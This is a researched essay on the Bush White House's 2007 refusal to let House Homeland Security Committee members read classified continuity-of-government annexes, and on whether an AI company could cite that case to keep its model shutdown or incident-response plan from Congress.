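# Secret Emergency Plans and Congress: The Continuity-of-Government Refusal and AI Companies' Shutdown Plans

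## Emergency plans, classified information and congressional oversight

In 2007, President George W. Bush's White House refused to let members of the House Committee on Homeland Security read the classified part of its plan for running the government after a catastrophe. A congressional committee could now ask to read the emergency plan of a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the company might also refuse, citing the 2007 case in its defense.

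The request would be for either a company's incident-response plan or its shutdown plan. An incident-response plan is a written procedure for detecting, containing, reporting and learning from a dangerous event involving the company's models. The shutdown plan is the part that sets out who may slow, suspend or switch off a model, on what grounds and how fast.

Whether the 2007 refusal helps the company depends first on who owns the plan. A president can classify a document or claim executive privilege, the power to withhold information from Congress or the courts to protect the work of the executive branch. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), calls that protection "far from absolute." A company can neither classify its own papers nor claim executive privilege, but it can cite trade secrets or the risk of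 sabotage. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for classification, lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government.

### Continuity of operations and continuity of government

The document withheld in the 2007 dispute was a continuity-of-government plan, though accounts often call it a continuity-of-operations plan. The difference affects any comparison with a company.

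The *Directive on National Continuity Policy* (2007), which President Bush signed on May 4, 2007, defines both continuity of operations (COOP) and continuity of government (COG). COOP is an effort "within individual executive departments and agencies" to keep their main functions going through many kinds of emergency, including local natural disasters, accidents and attacks. COG is a coordinated effort across the executive branch to keep the "National Essential Functions" going during a catastrophic emergency, defined as an incident that causes extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage or disruption. The directive lists eight such functions, including defending the Constitution, providing leadership visible to the nation and the world, and stabilizing the economy.

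If a fire closes one agency's headquarters, its COOP plan moves the staff to an alternate site, where the directive required them to be fully operational within 12 hours and able to continue for up to 30 days. COG covers broader emergencies, such as an attack that kills or scatters the leaders of several departments at once. Planners then have to decide who leads, from where, and which functions of the whole government come first. COOP supports COG because each agency's plan has to protect the agency functions that the national functions depend on.

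The public text of the directive runs to a few pages. Its continuity annexes are all classified except Annex A, which sorts agencies into categories. A copy of the directive that carries its two official numbers, *NSPD-51 and HSPD-20*, is headed "UNCLASSIFIED WITH TOP SECRET/CODEWORD ANNEXES." Representative Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, wanted to read the annexes. In a one-minute speech on the House floor, *America Needs a Plan to Provide for Continuity of Government*, DeFazio (2007) spoke of a plan for the "continued functioning of all three branches of the government." The directive has a third term for that, "enduring constitutional government," meaning cooperation among the branches under the president's coordination. DeFazio's imprecise wording is revealing because Congress was one of the institutions the 2007 plan was meant to preserve, which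 gave it a stake that it doesn't have in a company's plan.

Treating the case as a matter of COOP leads to the wrong lesson. The Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy* (2007) points out that plans for keeping an organization running are ordinary business practice and that many private industries have them. Federal planning differs because it also aims to preserve constitutional government. Even the general rules for agency-level planning are public. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which tells agencies how to run their continuity programs, permits its own unrestricted public release but orders agencies to protect the plans they write under it. What the White House withheld has no real private counterpart. If it had withheld only the sort of plan that any bank keeps, a bank or an AI company could more easily claim the same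 treatment. A shutdown plan is even less comparable, because its purpose is to stop something rather than keep it going.

The official definitions have changed since 2007. FEMA quotes a later presidential directive that says COG can be an effort within the legislative or judicial branch as well as the executive. A newer National Continuity Policy followed on January 19, 2025, and two months later the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) directed a review of it. The 2007 wording is still the right one to use for this dispute, which took place that year.

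### Levels, need to know and the House oath

The executive branch decides what to classify, and how highly. The Obama administration's order has three levels, which differ in the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorized disclosure:

| Level | Expected harm to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

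The official who classifies a document must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt. The order also forbids classifying anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. Bush's officials worked under an earlier order with the same three levels.

The order allows a person access to classified information only if they have been found eligible, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a "need to know", meaning that their official duties require the information. A high enough clearance is therefore not sufficient by itself. According to a government guide to the nondisclosure agreement, hosted by the document archive The Black Vault, the holder of the information must judge whether the person asking has a need to know.

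That rule works well inside an agency but badly between branches of government. Members of Congress do not go through the clearance process, because their election is treated as making them eligible, so disputes are about need to know. When a committee wants a White House document, the body it is overseeing decides whether it needs to see the document. Congress answers that overseeing the executive, voting money and writing laws are its official duties, and that it cannot perform them without the information. Kosseff (2007), in *Congressman Denied Access To Federal Post-Terror Attack Plans*, reported in The Oregonian that DeFazio's committee membership allowed him to examine classified material in a secure "bubbleroom" in the Capitol, but in 2007 it did not get him the annexes.

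Congress applies similar restrictions to itself, which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes. Since the 104th Congress, which began in 1995, every representative and House employee has had to swear an oath before seeing classified material: "I will not disclose any classified information received in the course of my service," except as the House or its rules allow. The Homeland Security Committee requires a further oath, modeled on the House intelligence committee's. Senators swear no such oath, though their cleared staff must sign nondisclosure agreements.

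Staff face tighter limits than members. A representative may have no more than two cleared aides, and neither may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, intelligence material restricted to people admitted to a particular compartment. Committee staff can hold clearances if the chair decides that their positions require it, but an aide shared between a committee and a member's office counts as personal staff. The 2007 annexes are marked "codeword", which usually indicates compartmented material, and under today's rules a member could not bring an office aide to help interpret them. A long technical plan is hard to judge in a secure room without an expert present.

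Access also varies by committee. The House Armed Services Committee opens its classified holdings to any representative with the necessary clearance and a need to know. The House intelligence committee can give a representative who is not on the committee full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing, and it decides whether that representative may take notes. It may also limit access at the executive branch's request.

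### The Gang of Eight

Notice of covert operations normally goes to the full intelligence committees of both chambers, but in certain highly sensitive situations the law allows the president to notify only eight leaders. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service also describes a custom in which the executive branch notifies only the four intelligence committee leaders, the "Four Corners," of other sensitive intelligence activities.

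Neither arrangement was designed for emergency plans. The Gang of Eight statute concerns covert operations, which include neither a plan for relocating the cabinet nor a procedure for switching off a commercial AI model. Both arrangements are relevant as a middle course between telling a whole committee and telling nobody. The drawback is that eight busy leaders can confirm that something exists but are poorly placed to test whether it would work.

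### The Speech or Debate Clause

An owner who gives Congress a secret has limited recourse if a member reveals it. Article I of the Constitution provides that "for any Speech or Debate in either House," members "shall not be questioned in any other Place." Prosecutors therefore cannot charge members for what they say in a debate or hearing, and private parties cannot sue them for it.

The best-known test of the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause came in 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and placed them in the record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected the conduct of Gravel and an aide at the hearing, but not their arrangements to have a private press publish the papers. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court refused to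 extend the protection to a senator's newsletters and press releases. The clause therefore protects a member who discloses a secret only if the disclosure is part of the legislature's work.

The House can still censure or even expel a member, and its Ethics Committee may investigate members over certain unauthorized disclosures of intelligence-related information. The oath is enforceable against members mainly through such discipline. All this applies no matter who owned the secret. A representative who read a company's shutdown plan into the record of a hearing would have the same immunity as one who read out a president's emergency plan. A president and a company can therefore both cite fear of disclosure by a member as a reason for secrecy, though how much weight it deserves depends on what the plan contains.

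### A committee's demand and a member's letter

News reports often say that "Congress" has asked for a document when one member has written a letter, which the recipient can legally ignore. Under House rules, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. Committees commonly let their chair, who comes from the majority party, decide when to do so.

In November 2026, Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, sent letters directing members of President Donald Trump's family and senior officials to preserve documents. Will Scharf, the president's counsel, replied that the Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel compliance, according to an account carried by ABC News. The Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and take control in January 2027. Garcia expects to become chair then, and the same request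 could come with a subpoena.

However, a letter signed by a committee chair is still a request, not a subpoena. The Columbus Free Press reported that in 2007 DeFazio first asked the White House orally and alone, then in a letter with the committee's chairman and a subcommittee chairman. The letter carried more political weight than the oral request.

### When the company works for the government

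An order on federal contractors that Trump signed on November 20, 2026, has made it harder to distinguish a president's secrets from a company's. Contractors and subcontractors must tell the White House and the relevant agency about any request from Congress concerning their "communications or work with the executive branch" (quoted in Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). They must then withhold any communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones, but agencies are required only to consider these penalties.

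According to the order, agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if Congress can get it from the contractors. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in an interview for *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026). She also warned that whistleblower law would not protect a contractor from losing its business for complying with a congressional request.

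An AI company that sells models to federal agencies is a contractor like any other. If a committee asked it for a shutdown plan covering a model that an agency uses, the White House could claim a right to help decide what the company discloses, at least for messages between the company and the agency. A claim of executive privilege would be much weaker for the company's own engineering procedures, which it writes for all its customers. The order still gives the company a commercial reason to be cautious about disclosing them.

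### Three senses of "precedent"

People who call the 2007 refusal a precedent may mean quite different things by the word, and the argument changes with the meaning.

Lawyers usually use "precedent" to mean a court ruling that lower courts must follow when the same question comes up again. *Gravel* is a precedent in this sense. A reader can identify one by checking which court ruled and on what question.

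Historians of Congress and the presidency often use "precedent" to mean an established practice between the branches, in which one branch repeatedly acts in a certain way and the other goes along until both treat it as normal. Notifying the Four Corners is one such practice; no statute created the group. Courts take these practices into account. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about committee subpoenas for a president's financial records held by private firms, the Supreme Court gave weight to the long history of presidents and Congress settling disputes over documents by negotiation. A single refusal that the other branch protests is weak evidence of a practice. Even an established practice between the branches does not automatically extend to a private company, which belongs to neither.

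In everyday argument, people often use a precedent as an analogy, reasoning that what was acceptable in one case should be acceptable in another. An analogy doesn't require a court ruling or long-standing practice, but it holds only where the same reasons apply. Suppose a White House withholds a plan from a committee because the plan lists where the country's leaders would shelter from an attack. That reason also applies to a company's shutdown plan if the plan contains information an attacker could use in a similar way, such as the names of the few employees who can cut off a model and how they would do it. It does not apply to a page describing how serious an incident must be before those employees act.

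## How the White House withheld its continuity plan in 2007

President Bush signed the directive on May 4, 2007, and the White House press office released it five days later. It has two numbers, NSPD-51 and HSPD-20, because Bush issued it as both a national security directive and a homeland security directive. Spencer Hsu, in the Washington Post's *Bush Changes Continuity Plan* (2007), reported that it ordered agencies to prepare for a surprise "decapitating" attack on the federal government and put the White House in charge of coordinating their plans. Many security analysts had described a surprise nuclear explosion in Washington as a growing concern since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The public text names no weapon, but it requires planners to assume they will get no warning and to disperse leaders, staff and facilities.

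### What the public text disclosed

DeFazio later called the published part of the plan "a little sketchy public version." That part has little on operations but covers policy in some detail. The first of its eight National Essential Functions, as the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents prints them, is to keep the government working under the Constitution, "including the functioning of the three separate branches of government." Besides the three named earlier, the others are maintaining relations with foreign nations, protecting the country and bringing attackers to justice, responding to the domestic effects of an attack, and providing critical federal services for health, safety and welfare.

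Besides meeting the 12-hour and 30-day standards, agencies had to protect their vital records, keep backup communications, test their plans every year, and write down who would succeed to each post and who could use its powers.

The president leads the continuity effort. The president's homeland security adviser serves as National Continuity Coordinator and develops policy with the national security adviser, but cannot give agencies orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security, as the president's "lead agent", writes the detailed requirements for agencies, runs exercises and assesses each agency's readiness every two years. From the public text alone, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any of these coordinators could make an agency comply, which is the sort of weakness an oversight committee looks for.

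### What stayed secret

The White House published only one annex, Annex A, and the public text does not give the total number. The best clues to the others' contents come from the Clinton White House's *Presidential Decision Directive 67* (1998), which Bush's directive replaced and which the government has since released in part.

The Clinton directive was available "on a strictly need-to-know basis." A contact in each agency decided who qualified, and readers of its classified portions needed a Top Secret clearance. A White House memo explained that the directive was "highly classified and its distribution limited" because many continuity plans were sensitive. Clinton's directive already contained the 12-hour and 30-day standards that Bush's directive repeated.

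Clinton's earlier directive said the executive branch intended to coordinate closely with the other two branches and, "as described in Annexes A and C, provide additional day-to-day support." So at least two of its annexes dealt partly with what the executive branch would do for Congress and the courts. Bush's directive similarly required an official chosen by the president's chief of staff to coordinate executive plans with those of the other branches and "allocate national assets efficiently." If Bush's annexes followed the older pattern, some of what DeFazio asked to read concerned Congress itself, but only people cleared to read them can confirm that.

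### The two refusals

Oregonians had been calling DeFazio's office, worried that the classified part of the plan concealed a conspiracy. DeFazio asked the White House for permission to read that part in the Capitol's secure room. Most of the public evidence about what followed comes from one reporter, Kosseff (2007). *DeFazio asks, but he's denied access* appeared in The Oregonian on July 20, and Newhouse News Service distributed a version four days later, which survives under the title *Congressman Denied Access To Post-Attack Continuity Plans*. Both are now easiest to find as copies on blogs.

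According to Kosseff, committee staff told DeFazio's office that the White House had first approved the request and then denied it. DeFazio learned of the denial on Wednesday, July 18. He did not know who had made the decision or why, and he had never before been denied documents he requested.

The reported approval is the most awkward detail for the White House, because it suggests that at least one official thought a committee member could safely read the annexes. But DeFazio's staff heard about it second-hand from committee staff, and Kosseff quotes nobody at the White House confirming it. An official may also have approved DeFazio's eligibility to see classified material before anyone considered the annexes in particular.

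Trey Bohn, an administration spokesman, would not explain the decision. He said that the White House did not discuss the access process through the press, and that "much of the information related to the continuity of government is highly sensitive." No other public reason appears in the accounts of the dispute. Bohn's statement explains little, since the annexes' classification already showed that they were sensitive, and the House has a secure room and an oath for such material. He gave no reason why those precautions would fail in this case.

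DeFazio then asked the committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, for help. Thompson and Christopher Carney, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, signed a letter with DeFazio renewing the request, and the White House refused again the following week. The surviving copy of DeFazio's statement about the second refusal, published in the Columbus Free Press, is undated. Judging by its references to "last month" and "last week," the letter probably went out in late July and the refusal came within days of DeFazio's speech on August 2.

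In that speech DeFazio told the House that the administration had "denied the entire Homeland Security Committee" access. This was an exaggeration, since only three Democrats had signed the letter and none of the accounts mentions a committee vote. Still, the White House had turned down the committee's chairman, so it was unlikely to give junior members access. DeFazio added that the administration was asking for trust after its handling of Hurricane Katrina and its warrantless wiretapping.

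### Explanations for the refusal

Norman Ornstein, who studied government continuity at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told Kosseff that he "cannot think of one good reason" to refuse a member of that committee. He blamed the refusal on a habit of overextending executive power. His criticism carried weight because he was a specialist at an institute politically aligned with the president, but the White House had given no reason for him to assess.

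DeFazio's statement offered three possible explanations. One was that no plan existed, since the administration had missed deadlines for other emergency plans. The directive makes this unlikely, at least for the annexes, which Bush attached and made part of it. But planning may well have been incomplete. Officials had 90 days to send the president a detailed implementation plan, and the deadline fell on August 2, the day of DeFazio's speech. The Congressional Research Service cites a finished implementation plan dated August 2007. If the work was still under way in July, the White House could have told Congress so without revealing anything.

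DeFazio's second possibility was that the plan went beyond the Constitution. Peter Dale Scott, a writer on secret government, took up this suspicion in CounterPunch (2008), quoting a planner from the 1980s whom the journalist James Mann had interviewed. The planners had considered whether to reconstitute Congress after a nuclear attack and decided that "it would be easier to operate without them." That is one unnamed person's recollection of a plan some twenty years older than Bush's, so it is no evidence about the 2007 annexes, but it does explain why a member of Congress might want to check them. The public text requires officials to follow the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act, which is evidence against the suspicion. Scott went too far in suggesting that if the White House held out against DeFazio, continuity planning had arguably superseded the Constitution, because a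 refused request cannot show that.

The third explanation, that the administration was "obsessively secretive," has the most support. In June 2008, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported a similar complaint from the Senate Appropriations Committee. The administration had classified recent homeland security directives on improvised explosives and cybersecurity, and many of the people responsible for carrying them out could not read them. But a secretive administration can have a good reason for keeping a particular secret, and DeFazio's list left out the possibility that the annexes were dangerous to share.

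### How far the dispute went

After the second refusal, DeFazio, Thompson and Carney discussed their options with House leaders. None of the published accounts mentions a formal claim of executive privilege, a subpoena or a lawsuit. At the end of March 2008, Scott wrote that Congress had held no hearings on the directive and that DeFazio still could not get the annexes. The accounts end there, so it is unclear whether DeFazio or anyone else on the committee later read them.

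The committee's restraint was partly a choice. Democrats controlled the House in 2007, and other committees were pressing the White House much harder. The House and Senate judiciary committees subpoenaed documents about the dismissal of several federal prosecutors, and that June Bush formally claimed executive privilege over the documents. The House Judiciary Committee sued in 2008, and a federal judge ruled that Harriet Miers, Bush's former White House counsel, had to appear before the committee. Nothing comparable happened over the continuity annexes, so Bush never had to give a legal reason for withholding them and no judge examined one.

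### The president's control of classified information

If the White House had given a legal reason, it would probably have cited *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) first. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a naval submarine facility in Washington State, lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that a civil service appeals board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision. It reasoned that the president's authority to control access to national security information "flows primarily from this Constitutional investment of power in the President" and exists apart from any grant by Congress.

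Presidents have relied on that sentence ever since. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) cites the statement Bush made when he signed an intelligence law in 2004. Bush said the executive branch would interpret several provisions on access to classified information in keeping with the president's constitutional authority. He made similar objections to other laws that required notice to Congress. So did President Trump in 2017, to a law that required 30 days' notice to Congress before the creation of new special access programs, which have unusually tight security. Trump expected to give the notice in most cases "as a matter of comity," or courtesy between branches.

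*Egan* is weaker support for the 2007 refusal than it looks. Its passage about the president's authority is dicta, meaning that the Court did not need it to decide the case and that it does not bind later courts. The dispute was over an employee's security clearance and involved no request from a congressional committee. The Court also limited its own deference, observing that judges were reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), it had suggested that Congress could set its own classification procedures, subject to whatever limits executive privilege imposes. Congress has done something similar in the Atomic Energy Act, which sets separate rules for nuclear secrets. The Supreme Court has never directly decided how far Congress may go in setting such rules.

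A president therefore has a serious argument for controlling classified papers inside the executive branch. The 2007 dispute left open whether that control entitles a president to refuse a committee's demand for them, and the question is still unsettled.

### Executive privilege

Classifying a document does not establish executive privilege, which is a separate argument for withholding it. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized that a president's confidential communications deserve protection, but it ordered President Nixon to surrender White House tapes for a criminal trial. The Court suggested that military and diplomatic secrets would deserve more deference, and it expressly left open how the privilege applies to demands from Congress.

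Two months earlier, the federal appeals court in Washington had rejected the Senate Watergate committee's demand for some of the same tapes because the committee had not shown that they were "demonstrably critical to the responsible fulfillment" of its work. By then another congressional committee had copies of several of them. DeFazio's committee could have made a better case on this point, since it had no other way to learn what the annexes contained. It would still have had to explain which of its duties it couldn't perform without them.

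The continuity annexes also fit the privilege imperfectly. The privilege exists mainly to let presidents get frank advice, whereas an annex to a signed directive contains instructions that agencies must carry out. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected a privilege claim over an unclassified foreign-aid directive from President Obama that had circulated well beyond his close advisers. The case is only a rough guide, because it concerned a public records request and the continuity annexes were highly classified, but it suggests that Bush would have done better to argue from national security than from the confidentiality of advice.

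Since 1982, when President Reagan set out the procedure in a memorandum, administrations have generally required the president to personally approve any claim of executive privilege against Congress. They usually make the claim only after negotiation has failed and Congress has issued a subpoena. Consistent with that practice, the White House did not claim privilege when it answered DeFazio's letter, so the absence of a claim does not mean that Bush's lawyers thought one would fail.

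### The duty to accommodate

In *United States v. AT&T*, which the federal appeals court in Washington considered in 1976 and again in 1977, the disputed secrets were in a private company's files. A House subcommittee had subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters asking it to carry out warrantless wiretaps. The company was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, arguing that disclosure would harm national security. The House entered the case to defend the subpoena.

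The judges twice declined to rule for either branch. They first told the two branches to negotiate. When the talks failed, they rejected both the executive's claim to absolute control over national security information and the House's claim that courts could not interfere with its subpoena. They wrote that each branch had an "implicit constitutional mandate to seek optimal accommodation" of the other's needs. They then outlined a compromise in which the subcommittee's staff could check edited papers against a sample of the originals, and a judge would settle disputes.

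*Egan* and *AT&T* differ on whether sharing secrets with Congress is a favor or an obligation. Bush's directive describes cooperation among the branches as "a matter of comity", a phrase Trump later used. Under *AT&T*, cooperation is a constitutional duty, although neither side is guaranteed what it wants. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Washington, but disputes between Congress and the White House usually end up there.

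Bush's officials did poorly by this standard. The committee had asked for very little, since DeFazio wanted only to read the annexes in a guarded room and had not requested copies or publication. None of the accounts mentions a counteroffer, such as a version without locations, an oral briefing for Thompson, or access for only the chairman and the senior Republican. The committee did not press hard enough to force a negotiation.

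Five years before it refused DeFazio, the Bush White House had taken a middle course. In March 2002, according to Democracy Now!'s *The U.S. Forms a Shadow Government of a Hundred* (2002), it gave congressional leaders a classified briefing on its contingency plans for a nuclear attack on Washington. This also went badly because Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, first heard of the briefing from a reporter. The White House blamed a scheduling problem. Even so, the briefing shows that the administration had thought it possible to discuss such plans with some members of Congress.

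Congress has sometimes obtained other secrets through persistence. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate committee that wanted the government to declassify records on American prisoners of war and missing personnel from the Vietnam War. The committee considered using a Senate procedure for disclosing secrets without the president's consent, but rejected it, partly because it applied only to documents the committee already had. Senators instead wrote to President George H. W. Bush and passed a resolution urging declassification, and he agreed. The House intelligence committee controls a similar procedure, but DeFazio could not have used it because the Homeland Security Committee did not have the annexes.

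### The best case for the White House

The White House never published a full defense of withholding the plan, so its best case has to be reconstructed. A continuity plan is likely to identify where leaders would go, who would take over from whom, and how they would communicate. An enemy with those details could attack the fallback arrangements along with the capital, and replacing a hardened shelter can take years. Even a small risk of disclosure might therefore be too much, however trustworthy the person reading the plan.

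DeFazio told Kosseff that the plan should concern every member of Congress, especially one on the Homeland Security Committee. By that reasoning, all 535 members could ask to read it, which strengthens the argument for withholding it, because an official might sensibly refuse the first request to avoid having to grant the rest. The White House could also argue that each branch is responsible for its own continuity programs under both Clinton's directive and Bush's, so Congress need not review the details of the president's plans, just as the executive branch does not run Congress's. Members already had the public text of Bush's directive, which set standards and identified the officials responsible for meeting them.

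This argument is partly persuasive. A committee can judge whether a relocation site is ready without every member knowing its address, and the White House had good reason to withhold such details from most members. But the argument supports a partial refusal much better than a total one. Officials could have removed addresses and names and still let Thompson read who takes command, what triggers the plan and how it provides for Congress.

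The committee's members also had a stronger claim to see the plan than most of Congress, because they oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. Its secretary was the president's lead agent for continuity, with duties that included exercises, assessments and grants. Most other members had no similar claim, which answers the worry about 535 people reading the plan. The committee's claim also holds even though each branch is responsible for its own continuity, because the executive branch had to coordinate its plans with those of Congress and could hardly do so if Congress might not know what it intended to do.

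The White House probably had authority to withhold some of the annexes, and it had a plausible security reason for doing so. But it did not justify refusing all of them to the committee's chairman, and it did not try to in public.

### The refusal as a precedent

No court ruled on the episode, so it set no legal precedent. *Egan* and *AT&T* did, but they support different conclusions, and neither concerned a continuity plan.

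The 2007 refusal is also weak evidence of an established practice. The White House refused twice within a few weeks, and a committee chairman objected. Congress's failure to follow up adds some weight, since practices between the branches often develop when one side lets a matter drop. The Congressional Research Service traces presidential continuity directives back to 1955, but this shows a long tradition of writing such plans, not of refusing to let committees read them. The 2002 briefing is evidence against a tradition of refusal.

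The refusal is more useful as an analogy, but only if the reasons behind it are considered. Bohn's phrase "highly sensitive" could equally describe a trade secret, a list of home addresses or an embarrassing memo, so a company that only repeated it would not have justified keeping its plan secret. The stronger reason, that someone who read the plan could use it to defeat the plan, can apply outside government. Anyone relying on that reason would have to show which pages would create the risk, which the White House did not do in 2007.

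### The policy now in force

Later presidents have rewritten the policy, and its public part has shrunk. Democracy Now!'s *Power Shifts in Plan for Shadow Government* (2009) cited a New York Times report that Bush had given military officials at the White House a larger operational role in the last weeks of his term, and that Obama had left the arrangement essentially intact. Obama replaced Bush's directive in 2016. President Biden replaced Obama's with National Security Memorandum 32 on January 19, 2025, his last full day in office.

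No public text of the memorandum seems to exist. FAS's list of Biden's national security memoranda ends at number 25, from October 2024. A short executive order that the Biden White House (2025) published the same day gives one detail, that section 3 of the memorandum describes a "Restricted Principals Committee." Under the order, that committee replaced an executive committee that Trump had set up in 2020 to govern continuity work. The order does not name the committee's members or describe its powers. In 2007 DeFazio could read the main text and ask for the annexes, but a congressional committee today would first have to request the main text.

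President Trump's Executive Order 14239 of March 18, 2025, put the memorandum under review, giving the national security adviser 180 days to examine all national continuity policies and recommend changes to the president. The law firm Wiley, in *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* (2025), put the deadline at September 15, 2025. In the order, Trump also criticized the government's "overlapping and overbroad 'functions'," including the National Essential Functions. He gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes, so the eight essential functions that Bush published may be changed or dropped.

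As far as public sources show, the administration has neither announced an outcome of the continuity review nor withdrawn Memorandum 32. The order did not require an announcement. It required the national security adviser to publish a new National Resilience Strategy, but on continuity it called only for recommendations to the president, with no report to Congress.

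## What Congress learned about other secret government emergency plans

Congress's access to secret emergency plans has varied widely, so the 2007 refusal is little guide to how it usually fares. No committee seems ever to have seen the emergency orders that presidents keep ready to sign, but congressional auditors have read and graded dozens of agency plans. Since 2019, a law has also entitled the armed services committees to see certain military orders, although the Pentagon has not always complied.

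### Presidential emergency action documents

Presidential emergency action documents are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials draft in advance so that a president can sign them as soon as a crisis begins. The Eisenhower administration created the first ones as part of its continuity-of-government planning for a nuclear attack, and later administrations prepared them for other emergencies too. None has ever been released or leaked, according to Elizabeth Goitein's 2022 testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*. Goitein co-directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University that campaigns for limits on emergency powers.

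The public knows about the early versions from other government records that mention them. Drafts from the first decades of the Cold War would have let officials detain "dangerous persons" inside the United States, impose forms of martial law, censor the news and restrict travel abroad. Others would have suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, or allowed searches and seizures under a general warrant. Some of these measures may have been illegal even in an emergency. The Constitution mentions suspending habeas corpus only in the article on Congress's powers, and the Fourth Amendment was written largely to prevent general warrants.

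Much less is known about the modern documents. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the Brennan Center obtained more than 500 pages from the George W. Bush Presidential Library about the 2004, 2006 and 2008 reviews of these documents. The library withheld another 6,000 pages in full because they are classified. The released pages are mostly paperwork about the reviews. The Brennan Center used them to reconstruct the subjects of a few of the modern documents in *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022).

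At least one of the documents would invoke a wartime power over communications. A law from the 1940s lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication." One official described the law as "very broad" in a handwritten note, and the Brennan Center warns that a president might now apply it to the internet. The Bush administration seems to have added three more documents on the same subject. It added eight altogether during its reviews, for a total of 56, and Goitein found the same number in effect in 2017.

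The evidence on detention is more indirect. According to a June 2008 memo, Justice Department lawyers were still revising one document "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion." The Brennan Center takes this to mean *Boumediene v. Bush*, in which the Court ruled that month that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, and concludes that the document concerned habeas corpus. The inference is reasonable, though the quoted line does not name the case. If it is right, a power that alarmed critics of the early drafts had remained in the drafts for half a century. It would also mean that government lawyers were checking the drafts against new rulings without prompting from Congress.

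Goitein found no evidence that any committee had ever received the documents. Presidents must report covert operations to Congress, but no law requires them to report these drafts. The records released by the Bush library show no sign that officials consulted Congress during the reviews, though the 6,000 withheld pages might. William Arkin, an expert on the documents, noticed that the released records deal mainly with civilian agencies and suggested that officials would have discussed the military's role at a higher level of classification.

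Security is a weaker reason for hiding these documents than for hiding a relocation site, since a draft order suspending habeas corpus does not reveal a target. Some drafts could still help an adversary, such as by showing which communications the government would cut first. Congress also has a stronger claim to see these documents than it had to see the annexes, because the orders depend on claims of legal power, and Congress wrote many of the laws behind those claims. Congress can amend a law that the executive branch is misreading, but it must first know about the misreading.

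### The disclosure bills

In 2020, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first bill to send the documents to committees. The House passed a version in December 2021 as part of the Protecting Our Democracy Act, but the Senate did not. The next serious attempt came in 2024, when Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, put a disclosure requirement in the REPUBLIC Act, a broader bill on emergency powers. The Senate homeland security committee sent the bill to the full Senate on December 19, 2024, but it died when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

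No version of the requirement has become law. Sixteen House Democrats revived it on September 9, 2025, in the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025). The bill went to the Budget Committee and six other committees in the Republican-controlled House. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. The incoming Democratic majorities could reintroduce it, but they would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

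The two recent bills have almost identical disclosure sections. Both would require the president to submit each new or revised document within three days of finishing it, and all existing ones within 15 days of the law taking effect. The documents would go to the Senate homeland security committee and the House oversight committee, but neither bill would require publishing them. Each committee's chair, senior minority member and designated staff would receive whatever clearances they needed, including for special access programs.

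This would end the executive branch's discretion over who needs to know, which was the obstacle in 2007. The definition might also have covered the continuity annexes, since it includes any plan that changes how the government operates once the president declares an emergency. But DeFazio's committee, House Homeland Security, is not on the list. The disclosure section also sets no penalty for a president who ignores it.

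### The National Program Office and the Iran-Contra hearings

President Reagan created the National Program Office by secret directive on September 14, 1982, to keep the government running through a nuclear war. Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired its supervising committee, whose members included the attorney general, the FBI director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, was its action officer.

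The office started with about $2.7 billion in classified funds. It spent most of the money on communications vans that could move around the country, because planners expected Soviet missiles to destroy the fixed command posts. It also arranged to lease space, power and water from private businesses during a crisis.

Some members of Congress must have approved the money, since the executive branch cannot lawfully spend what Congress has not appropriated. But members can approve a total without reading the plan behind it, and it is unclear how many knew what the money was for. The government already had command posts aboard Boeing E-4 aircraft, which were also hard for Soviet missiles to hit. A committee could at least have asked whether the country needed the vans as well, without learning where they would be parked.

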